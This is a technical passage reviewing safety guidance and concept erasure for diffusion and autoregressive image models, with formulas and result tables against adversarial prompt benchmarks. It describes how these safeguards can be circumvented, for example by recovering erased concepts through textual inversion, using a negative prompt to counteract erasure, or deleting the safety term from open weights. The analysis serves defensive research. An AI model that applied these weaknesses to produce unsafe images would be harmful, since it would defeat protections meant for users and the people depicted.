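concept presence = D(prompt, empty prompt) − D(prompt, negative prompt)

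Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another. The score is high when the prompt's pictures differ greatly from what an empty prompt gives but resemble what the negative prompt gives. For a diffusion model, noise predictions provide an estimate of both divergences. Each step contributes, up to a factor that depends on the noise level,

|conditional − unconditional|² − |conditional − negative|²

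where the squares are summed over all elements of the picture. In the earlier numerical example, the conditional prediction is 0.30, the unconditional one 0.20 and the negative one 0.28. The contribution is 0.10² − 0.02² = 0.0096, a positive number, because the prompt's prediction is closer to the negative one. With a conditional prediction of 0.14 it would be −0.016.

During sampling, the program adds two parts. The first is an average over the steps already taken, using the predictions that the sampler actually followed. For the second, which looks ahead, the program estimates the finished picture from the current noisy one and assumes that the possible finished pictures follow a bell curve around this estimate. This second part equals the current step's contribution multiplied by k/2, where a larger k means a narrower curve. Looking ahead matters a good deal. The unsafe rate on MMA-Diffusion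 was 16% with the chosen k of 16, but 39% with k = 2 and the threshold scaled to match.

The program then looks for the prediction closest to the conditional one that keeps the score at or below a threshold τ. The score changes linearly with the prediction, so the allowed predictions fill one side of a flat boundary, and the shortest route to them runs straight along the direction negative − unconditional. This gives an exact solution. If the score is at or below τ, the sampler uses the conditional prediction unchanged. If it is above τ, the sampler uses

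guided prediction = conditional − ω × (negative − unconditional)

ω = (concept presence − τ) / (k × |negative − unconditional|²)

Moving the prediction by ω along this direction lowers the score by k × ω × |negative − unconditional|², so this ω brings the score down to exactly the threshold.

In the numerical example, with k = 16, τ = 0 and no earlier steps, the score is 8 × 0.0096 = 0.0768 and ω is 0.75. The corrected prediction is 0.30 − 0.75 × 0.08 = 0.24, halfway between the unconditional and negative predictions. With a threshold of zero, the rule moves the prediction until it is no closer to the unwanted concept than to the empty prompt. Choi and colleagues found that multiplying ω by a further factor, λ₀, gave stronger protection. With their setting of λ₀ = 1.8, the corrected prediction in the example is 0.192.

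This weight grows in proportion to the excess, whereas the odds in Dynamic Negative Guidance rise sharply as p nears 1. The formula can still give a large correction if earlier steps have built up an excess and the negative and unconditional predictions then almost coincide at one step. The published algorithm has no cap for that case.

The threshold controls the trade-off between safety and preserving ordinary pictures. The FID values again measure distance from the unprotected model's pictures, on 1,000 ordinary captions.

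| Threshold τ | Unsafe, P4D | Unsafe, UnlearnDiffAtk | Unsafe, MMA-Diffusion | CLIP score (×100) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1% | 8% | 30.42 | 52 |
| 15 | 5% | 3% | 13% | 30.67 | 42 |
| 30 | 3% | 6% | 16% | 30.85 | 36 |
| 45 | 6% | 5% | 21% | 30.99 | 31 |

At τ = 0 the method changes ordinary images about as much as a static negative prompt, which had an FID of 52 in the same tests. The threshold therefore accounts for much of the method's advantage on harmless prompts. The multiplier λ₀ matters more for attacks. Lowering it from 1.8 to 1.4 raised the unsafe rate on MMA-Diffusion from 16% to 42%, while FID improved only from 36 to 32.

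### Where the guidance scale enters

Choi and colleagues say they apply classifier-free guidance but give no value for s. Their formulas start from the conditional prediction and leave open whether the correction comes before or after ordinary guidance. The order makes a large difference. The table continues the numerical example with s = 7.5, τ = 0 and λ₀ = 1.8, for which ordinary guidance alone gives 0.95.

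| Order of operations | Guided prediction | Effect of a higher s on the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the conditional prediction, then apply guidance | 0.14 | Grows in proportion to s |
| Apply guidance, then subtract the correction found for the conditional prediction | 0.84 | None |
| Apply guidance, then measure and correct the guided prediction | −0.33 | Grows because the measured presence rises |

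If the correction is computed from the conditional prediction and subtracted after guidance, raising the guidance scale s strengthens the prompt but not the protection. If the correction is applied before guidance, raising s strengthens both, as in Safe Latent Diffusion. If it is computed from the guided prediction, it would adapt to s automatically, because a prompt that guidance amplifies towards nudity would also exceed the threshold by more. An example with a single element exaggerates these differences, but anyone who copies the published k, τ and λ₀ into software with a different order of operations, or a different s, can't expect the same unsafe rate.

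### Results against static and dynamic negative prompts

Choi and colleagues compared the three approaches on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a random sampler, 50 steps and the same seven-term negative prompt for nudity. They counted an image as unsafe if NudeNet scored it above 0.6. For Dynamic Negative Guidance, they used their modified version at a temperature of 1.5.

| Method | Ring-A-Bell (three versions) | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | MMA-Diffusion | CLIP score (×100) | FID |
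|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 90–93% | 85.4% | 65.5% | 94.9% | 31.10 | – |
| Static negative prompt | 17–21% | 33.8% | 18.3% | 45.3% | 30.49 | 51.7 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance | 20–22% | 22.5% | 18.3% | 13.9% | 30.79 | 56.0 |
| Concept Removal Guidance | 1–2% | 2.6% | 5.9% | 16.4% | 30.85 | 36.1 |

Concept Removal Guidance has the lowest unsafe rate on every set except MMA-Diffusion and changes ordinary pictures the least. Its lead over Dynamic Negative Guidance depends partly on the chosen temperature. At a temperature of 2.0, Dynamic Negative Guidance would have beaten it on MMA-Diffusion by 8% to 16% and come close on UnlearnDiffAtk, but with a lower CLIP score. At 1.5, the two methods have nearly equal CLIP scores, so the table's comparison is fair in that respect.

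The sweeps of k, τ and λ₀ used P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk and MMA-Diffusion, attacks that also appear in the main results, so those results probably make the method look somewhat better than it is. However, the unsafe rate was just as low on Ring-A-Bell, which was not part of the sweeps.

Violence was again harder to remove than nudity. The table repeats the earlier shares of images that Q16 flagged on three versions of Ring-A-Bell and adds results for the two adaptive methods.

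| Method | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | CLIP score (×100) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 99.2% | 96.4% | 97.2% | 31.10 | – |
| Static negative prompt | 76.0% | 62.8% | 74.4% | 30.41 | 50.8 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance | 39.2% | 35.2% | 40.0% | 30.68 | 56.1 |
| Concept Removal Guidance | 29.6% | 25.2% | 28.0% | 30.84 | 37.6 |

Adapting the weight helped much more with violence than with nudity on Ring-A-Bell, where the dynamic and static prompts had about the same unsafe rate. But over a quarter of the violent prompts still produced a flagged image with the best method, though some of these may be false alarms by Q16.

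Each negative prompt covers only what it describes. With the nudity terms alone, Concept Removal Guidance still produced unsafe images for 87% to 91% of the violent prompts. Choi and colleagues also applied the two corrections one after the other, each with its own score. This reduced the unsafe rate to 5% on P4D and 22% to 26% on the violent prompts, but lowered the CLIP score to 30.66 and doubled the time per image compared with no protection.

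With a deterministic sampler, which adds no fresh noise, Concept Removal Guidance had an even clearer advantage over the static prompt. Its unsafe rate on MMA-Diffusion was 10%, against 60% for the static prompt, and its FID was 18, against 46. Choi and colleagues left Dynamic Negative Guidance out of this test, probably because its probability estimate relies on the random steps.

### Newer models

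The same comparison on Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3 gave smaller differences.

| Model and method | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | MMA-Diffusion | CLIP score (×100) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XL, no protection | 74.8% | 49.3% | 44.0% | 32.13 | – |
| XL, static negative prompt | 20.5% | 14.1% | 6.4% | 31.71 | 44.8 |
| XL, Dynamic Negative Guidance | 14.6% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 31.52 | 50.3 |
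| XL, Concept Removal Guidance | 6.0% | 7.7% | 1.6% | 32.07 | 44.8 |
| 3, no protection | 67.5% | 54.2% | 48.6% | 31.90 | – |
| 3, static negative prompt | 13.9% | 20.4% | 9.0% | 31.72 | 35.8 |
| 3, Dynamic Negative Guidance | 13.2% | 18.3% | 2.4% | 31.78 | 34.1 |
| 3, Concept Removal Guidance | 6.0% | 8.5% | 2.4% | 31.78 | 35.5 |

On Stable Diffusion 3 and XL, Concept Removal Guidance still had less than half the static prompt's unsafe rate on P4D, but it lost almost all its advantage on ordinary pictures, where the two methods had about the same FID. The threshold may explain this loss on Stable Diffusion 3, because Choi and colleagues set it to 0, the value at which the method also lost its FID advantage on version 1.4. They also needed k = 1,024 instead of 16, which they attribute to a different noise schedule. For XL, they kept k at 16 but raised the threshold to 75. A developer who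 moves the method to another model would need a set of attack prompts to find new settings.

### Weak points of the presence score

The score measures the presence of whatever the negative prompt describes, so the results depend on the prompt's wording. When Choi and colleagues switched to Grok's keywords, the unsafe rate of Concept Removal Guidance rose from 2.6% to 5.3% on P4D and from 16% to 27% on MMA-Diffusion, but fell slightly on UnlearnDiffAtk. They acknowledge that good negative prompts are hard to write when users can ask for anything.

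The score is also an approximation. It assumes a perfectly trained model, replaces an average over many possible noisy pictures with the single path the sampler took, and treats the uncertainty about the finished picture as a bell curve. To check the score, Choi and colleagues plotted it against NudeNet's for pictures made from adversarial and ordinary prompts, and found a strong positive correlation. So the score tracks nudity as judged by NudeNet, which is also the detector used to measure the unsafe rate. They call the score a surrogate signal and warn against reading it as proof that a picture is harmful.

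Subtle prompts and attacks that adapt to the defence may still get through. Adaptive attacks are the more serious risk for a public service. The attack sets in these tests predate the method, so they do not show what an attacker could achieve by searching for prompts that keep the presence score just below the threshold.

### Correcting only part of the picture

Concept Removal Guidance computes one weight per step and applies it to the whole picture, including the background behind a nude figure. *SP-Guard* (Yu and Moon, 2025) adjusts the strength to the prompt and corrects only parts of the picture. It builds on the formula of Safe Latent Diffusion, in which the guidance scale multiplies the safety term. Yu and Moon object that the safety term's weight grows where the prompt and the unsafe concept differ more, when it should be strongest where the two agree.

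SP-Guard first runs ten steps without protection. At each one, it computes the cosine similarity between two directions: from the unconditional to the conditional prediction, and from the unconditional to the prediction for an unsafe concept. The similarity is 1 if the two directions are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. The risk score for the prompt is the average over the ten steps, for whichever unsafe concept gives the highest average. From then on, each element has the weight

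weight = λ(t) × risk score × mask

A negative risk score counts as 0, so a prompt that points away from every unsafe concept gets no correction. The factor λ(t) starts at 4 and drops to 1 in the later steps to avoid artefacts. The mask is 1 plus the local similarity, so between 1 and 2, for the tenth of the elements that the unsafe concept would change most, and 0 for the rest. With a risk score of 0.5 and a local similarity of 0.5, the weight early in sampling is 4 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 3, three times the cap on Safe Latent Diffusion's weight before momentum. At s = 7.5, the push away from the concept is 22.5 times the difference between the safety and unconditional predictions.

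The mask covers a tenth of the elements at every step, however much of the picture is unsafe, so only the risk score distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. The printed formula also uses the absolute value of the local similarity, so a place where the prompt pushes directly against the unsafe concept would get as much extra weight as one where the prompt pushes directly towards it.

Yu and Moon tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and averaged the unsafe rates from four detectors, including NudeNet, Q16 and Stable Diffusion's own safety checker.

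| Method | I2P | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiffAtk | FID, ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 25% | 79% | 67% | 27% | 19.4 |
| Negative prompt | 15% | 73% | 57% | 20% | 24.7 |
| SP-Guard | 11% | 25% | 49% | 15% | 20.8 |

SP-Guard hardly worsens FID, measured here against real photographs. Its protection is uneven, because nearly half of the MMA-Diffusion pictures still count as unsafe. Safe Latent Diffusion's Max preset protected better on every set except Ring-A-Bell, but its FID was 33.9. Yu and Moon note that their method slows sampling and that developers still have to tune λ(t) and the share of elements in the mask.

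A tenth of the elements only roughly approximates the unsafe part of an image. *Detect-and-Guide* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) locates that part with the kind of cross-attention maps that Ban and colleagues used to follow negative prompts. Using the map for the words "nude person" failed because it spread into the background and also highlighted a cat, apparently since cats wear no clothes.

They therefore kept the network unchanged and adjusted the numerical representation of the words. Their training set had only five unsafe and three safe pictures. A segmentation program outlined the exposed skin in the unsafe pictures, leaving out hair and faces. The safe pictures included dogs and cats as examples of what to ignore. Training adjusted the representation until its attention map matched the outlines at every noise level. The resulting map worked on new pictures and styles, and a phrase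 such as "a nude wall" gave few values above 0.5, the level that counts as a detection.

During sampling, the map determines where the correction applies and how strong it is. The correction is stronger where the map is more confident and when the detected region is larger. The guidance scale, 7.5 by default, also multiplies the safety term, so raising it strengthens both the prompt's influence and the correction inside the detected region. Because the map works even on very noisy images, the method doesn't need an unprotected warm-up like Safe Latent Diffusion's. The learned representation detects only sexual content, so other kinds of harm would need their own labelled images.

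### Deciding whether to correct at all

Two methods from 2026 add an explicit decision at each step about whether to intervene. *Decoupled Safety Control*, the add-on that greatly strengthened Safe Latent Diffusion against adversarial prompts, evaluates each candidate correction by how well it opposes the unsafe part of the current predictions, how compatible it is with the harmless part, and how much the two parts overlap. It discards candidates that would damage too much of the harmless content, then picks the one that best matches the unsafe evidence. If no candidates remain, it leaves the underlying method's step unchanged.

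The add-on also works on SAFREE, a method that filters unsafe meaning out of the prompt's numerical representation. It cut SAFREE's unsafe rate from 28% to 3% on Ring-A-Bell, from 35% to 14% on UnlearnDiffAtk and from 60% to 17% on MMA-Diffusion. The CLIP score (×100) fell from 31.0 to 30.4, and each image took 0.16 seconds longer to generate. Replacing any one of the add-on's five stages with SAFREE's default behaviour raised the rate on MMA-Diffusion to between 39% and 49%, so the protection depends on all five stages. The paper notes that released prompt sets and automatic detectors do not cover all real uses, and that people may still find ways around the safeguard.

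*ASCG* (Kil, Park and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written concept with a small classifier, trained on 6,000 pictures to recognise four categories from the noisy picture itself: ordinary objects, clothed people, nudity, and clothed people with the colour distortions that excessive guidance causes. At each step, the classifier gives a score for nudity and a map of where it detects nudity. If the score is high enough, the sampler moves the picture towards "clothed person" and away from "nude", mainly within the mapped region. Otherwise it leaves the prediction unchanged. The threshold for intervening is low, since the score only has to fall above the lowest tenth of a bell curve fitted to the training pictures.

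The measured safety gain depends on which classifier judges the images. Kil and colleagues used the vision model Qwen3-VL to sort them into safe, partial nudity, full nudity, and irrelevant to the prompt, and also ran NudeNet on them.

| Prompts | Full nudity, without and with ASCG | Partial nudity, without and with ASCG | Flagged by NudeNet, without and with ASCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 43%, 10% | 34%, 48% | 64%, 70% |
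| Ring-A-Bell | 75%, 9% | 10%, 44% | 68%, 70% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 77%, 41% | 15%, 43% | 95%, 88% |

By NudeNet's count, the method made results slightly worse on two of the three sets. Kil and colleagues count both safe and partial pictures as successes, and by that measure it made large gains, for example from 22% to 84% on Ring-A-Bell. They argue that NudeNet flags swimwear as nudity and passes pictures that excessive guidance has reduced to noise. Both complaints are reasonable, but they don't settle whether the method works, because much of its effect is to turn full nudity into partial nudity. For an operator who wants no exposed bodies, the relevant figure is the share of pictures that Qwen3-VL classified as safe. With ASCG, that share was 41% on UnlearnDiffAtk, 39% on Ring-A-Bell and 16% on MMA-Diffusion, while SAFREE alone reached 75%, 58% and 55%.

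## Guidance built into the model's weights

All the defences described so far run during sampling, so they offer little protection once a model's weights are public. A user with the weights can delete the safety term from the code as easily as users disabled Stable Diffusion's safety checker. Concept erasure avoids this problem by changing the weights themselves. One influential version takes its training target from the guidance formula, which changes how the guidance scale affects the finished model.

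### The guidance formula as a training target

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, presented a method known as ESD, short for Erased Stable Diffusion. It needs a short description of the concept, such as "nudity", and no pictures. The aim is a model that produces each picture x with a probability proportional to

p(x) / p(c | x)^η

Here c is the concept and η is the erasure strength. The more clearly a picture shows the concept, the less likely it becomes. The step from Bayes' rule that motivates ordinary guidance turns this aim into a target for the noise prediction:

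new conditional prediction = unconditional − η × (conditional − unconditional)

Both predictions on the right come from a frozen copy of the original model. The target is what ordinary guidance would give at a scale of −η. In the earlier example, where the unconditional prediction is 0.20 and the conditional one is 0.30, the target is 0.10 at η = 1 and −0.10 at η = 3.

Training uses a second, trainable copy of the model. At each of 1,000 steps, the program uses this copy and the concept prompt to make a partly denoised picture. It then runs the frozen copy on that picture twice, with and without the concept prompt, and adjusts the second copy's weights to bring its conditional prediction closer to the target. The finished model needs no extra computation during sampling.

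### What the guidance scale does after erasure

Write d for the original model's conditional prediction minus its unconditional one, which is the direction that adds the concept. Suppose that training has reached its target and has left the unconditional prediction alone. Putting the new conditional prediction into the guidance formula gives

guided prediction = unconditional + s × (−η × d) = unconditional − s × η × d

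After erasure, the sampler pushes away from the concept with a strength of s × η. At s = 7.5 and η = 1, the numerical example gives 0.20 − 0.75 = −0.55, where the original model gave 0.95. Raising the guidance scale should therefore lower the unsafe rate on prompts that name the concept, whereas it raises the rate in an unprotected model. By the idealised odds formula, if a prompt has an unsafe share of 20% at s = 1 and the baseline is 5%, the share after erasure with η = 1 would be about 1.1% at s = 1 and 0.2% at s = 2.

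The result depends on the training target. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) includes a training term that moves the concept prompt's output towards the original model's unconditional output, which corresponds to η = 0. If the training succeeds, the concept prompt acts like an empty prompt, and changing s has no effect on the output.

By the same algebra, a negative prompt could counteract erasure. If "nudity" is the negative prompt for a model from which ESD has erased nudity, the negative prediction is unconditional − η × d. Subtracting it with the usual weight of s − 1 adds (s − 1) × η × d to the result, which pushes the image towards nudity. The effect would probably be weaker in a real model, but using the negative prompt could be worse than using none.

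### When the derivation fails

A user's prompt is rarely the exact text used for training. For any given prompt, let *a* be the fraction of the original push towards the concept that remains in the edited model's prediction. This fraction is −η for the training prompt and close to 1 for a prompt that the erasure barely affects. Guidance multiplies the remaining push by *s*, so a higher scale makes the picture safer only if *a* is negative. Attackers look for prompts where *a* is positive, and a high guidance scale helps them.

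The unconditional prediction may also change, depending on which weights the developer edits. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-x, which edits only the cross-attention layers, where the text enters the network, for removing an artist's style. For nudity they recommend ESD-u, which edits the other layers. These process the image regardless of the prompt, so ESD-u works even when the concept isn't in the prompt. On I2P's sexual prompts at η = 3, the unsafe rate was 12% with ESD-u and 23% with ESD-x, compared with 35% for the original model.

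This broader protection comes at the expense of the assumption behind the formula. Suppose that training moves the unconditional prediction a fraction r of the way to the concept prompt's new prediction. The push away from the concept is then

η × [s − (s − 1) × r]

| Share r of the change that reaches the unconditional prediction | Push at s = 2 | Push at s = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2η | 7.5η |
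| 0.5 | 1.5η | 4.25η |
| 1 | η | η |

If the two predictions move together all the way, the guidance scale no longer matters for the concept prompt.

For innocently worded prompts, raising the guidance scale s may instead make nudity more likely. If ESD-u shifts the conditional and unconditional predictions by the same amount, the shift cancels in the difference that s multiplies. The protection then stays the same at every scale, while any pull towards nudity from the prompt still grows with s. Most I2P prompts don't name what makes their pictures unsafe, so the s × η formula isn't enough to predict how the scale would affect an ESD-u model's unsafe rate on I2P.

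Other erasure methods deliberately change the unconditional prediction. *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process* (2025) trains the conditional prediction towards ESD's target with η = 1 and optimises the unconditional prediction separately.

### Raising the erasure strength

Gandikota and colleagues varied η and ran their tests at s = 7.5, so their results show the effect of η but not of s. The table gives their figures for ESD-u with nudity as the erased concept.

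| Erasure strength η | Nudity removed | Unsafe rate, I2P sexual prompts | Drop in accuracy on ordinary objects | FID, ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | – | 35% | – | 14.5 |
| 1 | 83% | 16% | 7% | 13.7 |
| 3 | 88% | 12% | 14% | 17.3 |
| 10 | 92% | 8% | 34% | – |

The fourth column is based on a separate classifier's attempts to identify ten kinds of object, such as parachutes and golf balls, in pictures. Raising η from 1 to 10 halves the remaining nudity but does about five times as much damage to unrelated objects.

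At s = 7.5 and η = 1, the idealised formula already predicts almost no nudity for prompts close to the training text. The remaining nudity therefore probably comes from prompts to which the erasure generalises poorly. A larger η has little effect on those prompts, which would explain why a tenfold increase reduces nudity so little.

Erasing "nudity" at η = 1 reduced violence only slightly, from 43% to 37% of pictures for violent prompts. Erasing Safe Latent Diffusion's list of 20 terms instead reduced it to 24%, and the result for sexual prompts was almost the same as when erasing "nudity" alone.

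### Steering away from a concept or destroying it

Gandikota and colleagues argued that users can't circumvent the erasure even if they have the weights, but later tests contradict this. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways erasure might work. In guidance-based avoidance, the model learns to steer away from the concept when a prompt asks for it, but may still be able to draw it. In destruction-based removal, the model becomes unlikely to draw the concept under any prompt, though the prompt still steers in its original direction.

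They tested both kinds on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ten kinds of object and three art styles. ESD and UCE, which calculates new cross-attention weights directly, behaved mostly like avoidance. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the concept, behaved more like destruction. So did task vectors, a method that trains the model to produce more of the concept and then moves the weights in the opposite direction.

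The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept, and then the classifier's accuracy on unrelated concepts. Textual inversion searches for a numerical input that brings the concept back. In the completion test, the original model ran the first five of 50 sampling steps and the edited model finished the picture.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Textual inversion | Completion | Unrelated concepts |
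|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4% | 71% | 43% | 75% |
| ESD-x | 4% | 66% | 38% | 71% |
| ESD-u | 1% | 32% | 33% | 70% |
| Task vectors | 2% | 6% | 2% | 60% |
| Gradient ascent | 1% | 1% | 1% | 52% |

All five methods appear to remove the concept when tested with ordinary prompts. But the search recovers it from the ESD and UCE models in a third to almost three-quarters of cases, which shows that these models kept much of their ability to draw it. The search is less successful against gradient ascent and task vectors, but these methods do more damage to unrelated concepts.

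The two kinds overlap. STEREO, a method that trains against adversarial prompts, resisted textual inversion almost as well as task vectors did. But when the original model ran ten steps instead of five, the STEREO model completed the erased concept in 21% of cases. Lu and colleagues did not test nudity or violence, and they give violence as an example of an abstract concept beyond the study's scope.

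The s × η derivation applies only to avoidance, because it requires the edited model to reverse the direction d. If destruction leaves d intact, a higher scale still pushes towards the concept, as in an unprotected model. The earlier prompt, for example, had a 20% unsafe share at s = 1 and a 5% baseline. If destruction cut the odds of an unsafe picture a thousandfold for both that prompt and the empty one, the odds formula would give an unsafe share of 0.03% at s = 1, 0.6% at s = 3 and 86% at s = 7.5. The formula exaggerates such changes, and a badly damaged model may draw a related or distorted object instead. Still, a test at a low scale could make a destructive method look safer than it would be at the default scale.

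### SafeCFG across guidance scales

Pan and colleagues trained for the property that the ESD derivation predicts, without changing the image model. Their SafeCFG adds a small network that reads the user's prompt and produces a replacement for the empty prompt in the guidance formula. For harmless prompts, training makes the replacement's noise prediction match the unconditional one, which leaves ordinary guidance as it was. For harmful prompts, the target is

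replacement prediction = 2 × conditional − unconditional

This lies beyond the conditional prediction, so moving away from it reverses the guidance. With w = s − 1, a harmful prompt gives

guided prediction = conditional − w × (conditional − unconditional)

At w = 1 the harmful prompt has no influence, and at higher values the sampler moves away from the prompt's content. In the numerical example at w = 6.5, the replacement prediction is 0.40 and the guided prediction is −0.35. Because the small network is separate from the image model, anyone running an open model could leave it out.

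Pan and colleagues measured the result on I2P at seven guidance settings, given as values of w in the paper's formula. They used NudeNet to detect nudity and Q16 to detect violence and illegal activity.

| Setting | Nudity, ordinary guidance | Nudity, SafeCFG | Violence, ordinary guidance | Violence, SafeCFG | Illegal activity, ordinary guidance | Illegal activity, SafeCFG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
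| 0 | 11% | 11% | 39% | 39% | 29% | 29% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 11% | 43% | 31% | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | 53% | 6% | 44% | 24% | 34% | 17% |
| 4.5 | 51% | 7% | 43% | 20% | 33% | 12% |
| 6 | 56% | 5% | 44% | 19% | 35% | 11% |
| 7.5 | 61% | 4% | 45% | 14% | 36% | 10% |
| 9 | 60% | 4% | 45% | 12% | 37% | 9% |

The columns for ordinary guidance also show results for an unprotected model across a range of guidance settings, so the earlier statement that nobody appears to have published such a sweep is wrong. Nudity rises more than fivefold, with most of the rise happening by setting 3. The odds formula would produce this levelling-off on a mixed set of prompts once those above the baseline almost always give unsafe images and the others almost never do. Some of the rise may instead be a measurement error, if NudeNet misses bodies in the poorer images made without guidance. Violence and illegal activity rise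 by only six to eight percentage points, perhaps partly because Q16's false alarms hide some of the change.

With SafeCFG, all three rates fall as the scale rises, so measurements support the claim that a higher scale improves erasure. The results may overstate how well the method works, because Pan and colleagues took some of the small network's training prompts from I2P, and the test may include some of the same prompts.

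The claim that quality also improves has weaker support. SafeCFG's scores follow the pattern already described for ordinary guidance, with FID worsening above setting 1.5 while the Inception and aesthetic scores rise. Ordinary guidance has a better FID at each setting above 0, but by less than half a point. These measurements show that SafeCFG reduces quality only slightly at a given scale, but not that raising the scale makes pictures better in general. The paper supports that claim mainly with example pictures.

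Pan and colleagues also compared SafeCFG with other defences at a guidance scale of 7.5, but the comparison looks unreliable. For sexual and violent prompts, their rates for three strengths of ESD and all four presets of Safe Latent Diffusion match previously published rates to the percentage point. The earlier papers counted an image as harmful if either NudeNet or Q16 flagged it, and reported a rate of 35% for the unprotected model on sexual prompts. Pan and colleagues report 61% for the unprotected model, using NudeNet alone. They probably took the other defences' figures from the earlier papers, in which case their table mixes two ways of counting.

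A second method in the paper does change the image model's weights. It measures the distance between SafeCFG's replacement for the empty prompt and the real empty prompt. This distance is about 0.9 for harmless prompts and mostly 1.1 to 1.5 for harmful ones, so prompts need no labels. When the distance is below a threshold, the model learns to keep its original prediction. Above the threshold, the target is close to ESD's, but η is multiplied by a factor that starts at 2.7 and grows with the distance, so the same η has a stronger effect than in ESD.

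| η | Training steps | Nudity | Illegal activity | Violence | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | – | 61% | 36% | 46% | 14.2 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 42% | 27% | 36% | 17.5 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 26% | 27% | 37% | 22.5 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 25% | 24% | 36% | 19.0 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 16% | 25% | 36% | 25.0 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 9% | 23% | 32% | 19.2 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 7% | 22% | 31% | 24.1 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, raising η from 1 to 5 at 1,000 training steps removes most of the nudity and adds less than 2 points to FID. Doubling the training steps adds about 5 points to FID at every η and, at η = 5, removes hardly any more nudity. Violence stays above 30% throughout. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, a higher η and longer training also reduce nudity, from 36% to 4% at the strongest setting.

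### Erasure strength in autoregressive models

Some newer image generators are autoregressive, which means that they build a picture from a sequence of small coded pieces, or tokens, and predict each one from those before it. Guidance works on them too, but it combines scores for the possible next tokens instead of noise predictions. Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *OBLIVIATE*, carried ESD's target over to these models:

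target scores = unconditional − η × (conditional − unconditional)

A direct translation of the method took the conditional and unconditional scores from two separately generated pictures. The scores soon corresponded to different scenes, and training ruined the model before it removed the concept. Shakibania and colleagues therefore generate one picture with the harmful prompt and compute both sets of scores on its tokens. They train on the whole sequence at once and match the full distribution over possible next tokens, since several tokens can continue a picture almost equally well.

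They erased nudity from three models and measured the share of pictures in which NudeNet found exposed intimate body parts. They computed FID on 10,000 pictures from a general benchmark.

| Model and default sampling scale | η | T2I-RiskyPrompt | I2P | Ring-A-Bell | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid, 7.0 | No erasure | 45.8% | 17.8% | 91.6% | 14.2 |
| | 1 | 7.0% | 5.6% | 1.1% | 14.7 |
| | 2 | 3.7% | 5.3% | 3.2% | 15.4 |
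| | 3 | 3.2% | 3.9% | 4.2% | 16.1 |
| | 4 | 6.5% | 3.7% | 4.2% | 16.5 |
| Emu3-Gen, 3.0 | No erasure | 45.9% | 7.7% | 82.1% | 12.1 |
| | 1 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 11.6% | 15.3 |
| | 1.5 | 3.2% | 1.0% | 10.5% | 20.6 |
| | 2 | 2.6% | 0.9% | 5.3% | 25.6 |
| Janus-Pro, 5.0 | No erasure | 62.1% | 14.4% | 55.8% | 12.4 |
| | 1 | 33.5% | 7.3% | 1.1% | 12.6 |
| | 10 | 18.1% | 5.2% | 1.1% | 12.3 |
| | 12 | 20.4% | 5.9% | 0% | 13.1 |

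Shakibania and colleagues conclude that a larger η generally strengthens erasure but lowers quality. Emu3-Gen fits this pattern best, with FID rising from 15.3 to 25.6 as η doubles. Liquid's quality declines steadily, but its unsafe rate on T2I-RiskyPrompt rises again at η = 4. Its small increase on Ring-A-Bell, from 1.1% to 4.2%, may be chance, because the percentages fit a set of 95 pictures, where the difference would be three pictures. In Janus-Pro, FID barely changes with η.

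The wording used to describe the concept can matter more than η. Emu3-Gen's average unsafe rate over four benchmarks was 28% with a short description of explicit content and 5% with a longer one. Gore was harder to remove than nudity, and 39% to 78% of images for bloody prompts remained unsafe, depending on the model.

A developer chooses the erasure strength η once, before training, and it affects the erased concept and whatever resembles it. The person running the model chooses the sampling scale s for each picture, and it affects every prompt. If the unconditional scores stay the same, the push away from the concept is again s × η. The default settings give 14 for Liquid, 3 for Emu3-Gen and 50 for Janus-Pro, so the product can't be used to rank different models by safety. Shakibania and colleagues used each model's default sampling settings and varied only η, so a higher s is untested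 here too.

The notation adds to the confusion, because Shakibania and colleagues also write η for the ordinary guidance scale in their negative-prompt formula, and Pan and colleagues use it for both the extra guidance at sampling and the strength of training.

### Guidance distillation

Guidance-distilled models such as FLUX.1-dev also have the guidance formula trained into their weights, but only to save time, so unsafe concepts remain in place. Given a guidance value g as an input, the network produces in a single run

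single prediction ≈ unconditional + g × (conditional − unconditional)

*SafeRoPE* (2026) describes FLUX.1-dev and the faster FLUX.1-schnell as distilled variants of FLUX.1-pro. According to Ziv and Sharif, FLUX.1-schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo have a fixed guidance strength built into their weights instead of taking it as an input. Users of these two models can't lower the guidance to reduce the rate of unsafe images, or raise the guidance by accident.

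A single prediction leaves no place for a negative prompt, so using one requires a second run of the network and the ordinary formula on top. Both predictions already contain guidance at strength g. If the distilled model is accurate, combining them at an outer scale s gives

guided prediction = (1 − g) × unconditional + g × s × conditional − g × (s − 1) × negative

With g = 3.5 and s = 2, the weight on the user's prompt is 7 and the weight against the negative prompt is 3.5. Raising g increases both weights in proportion, whereas raising s also changes their ratio. As in other models, a negative prompt has no effect when the outer scale s is 1, whatever the value of g.

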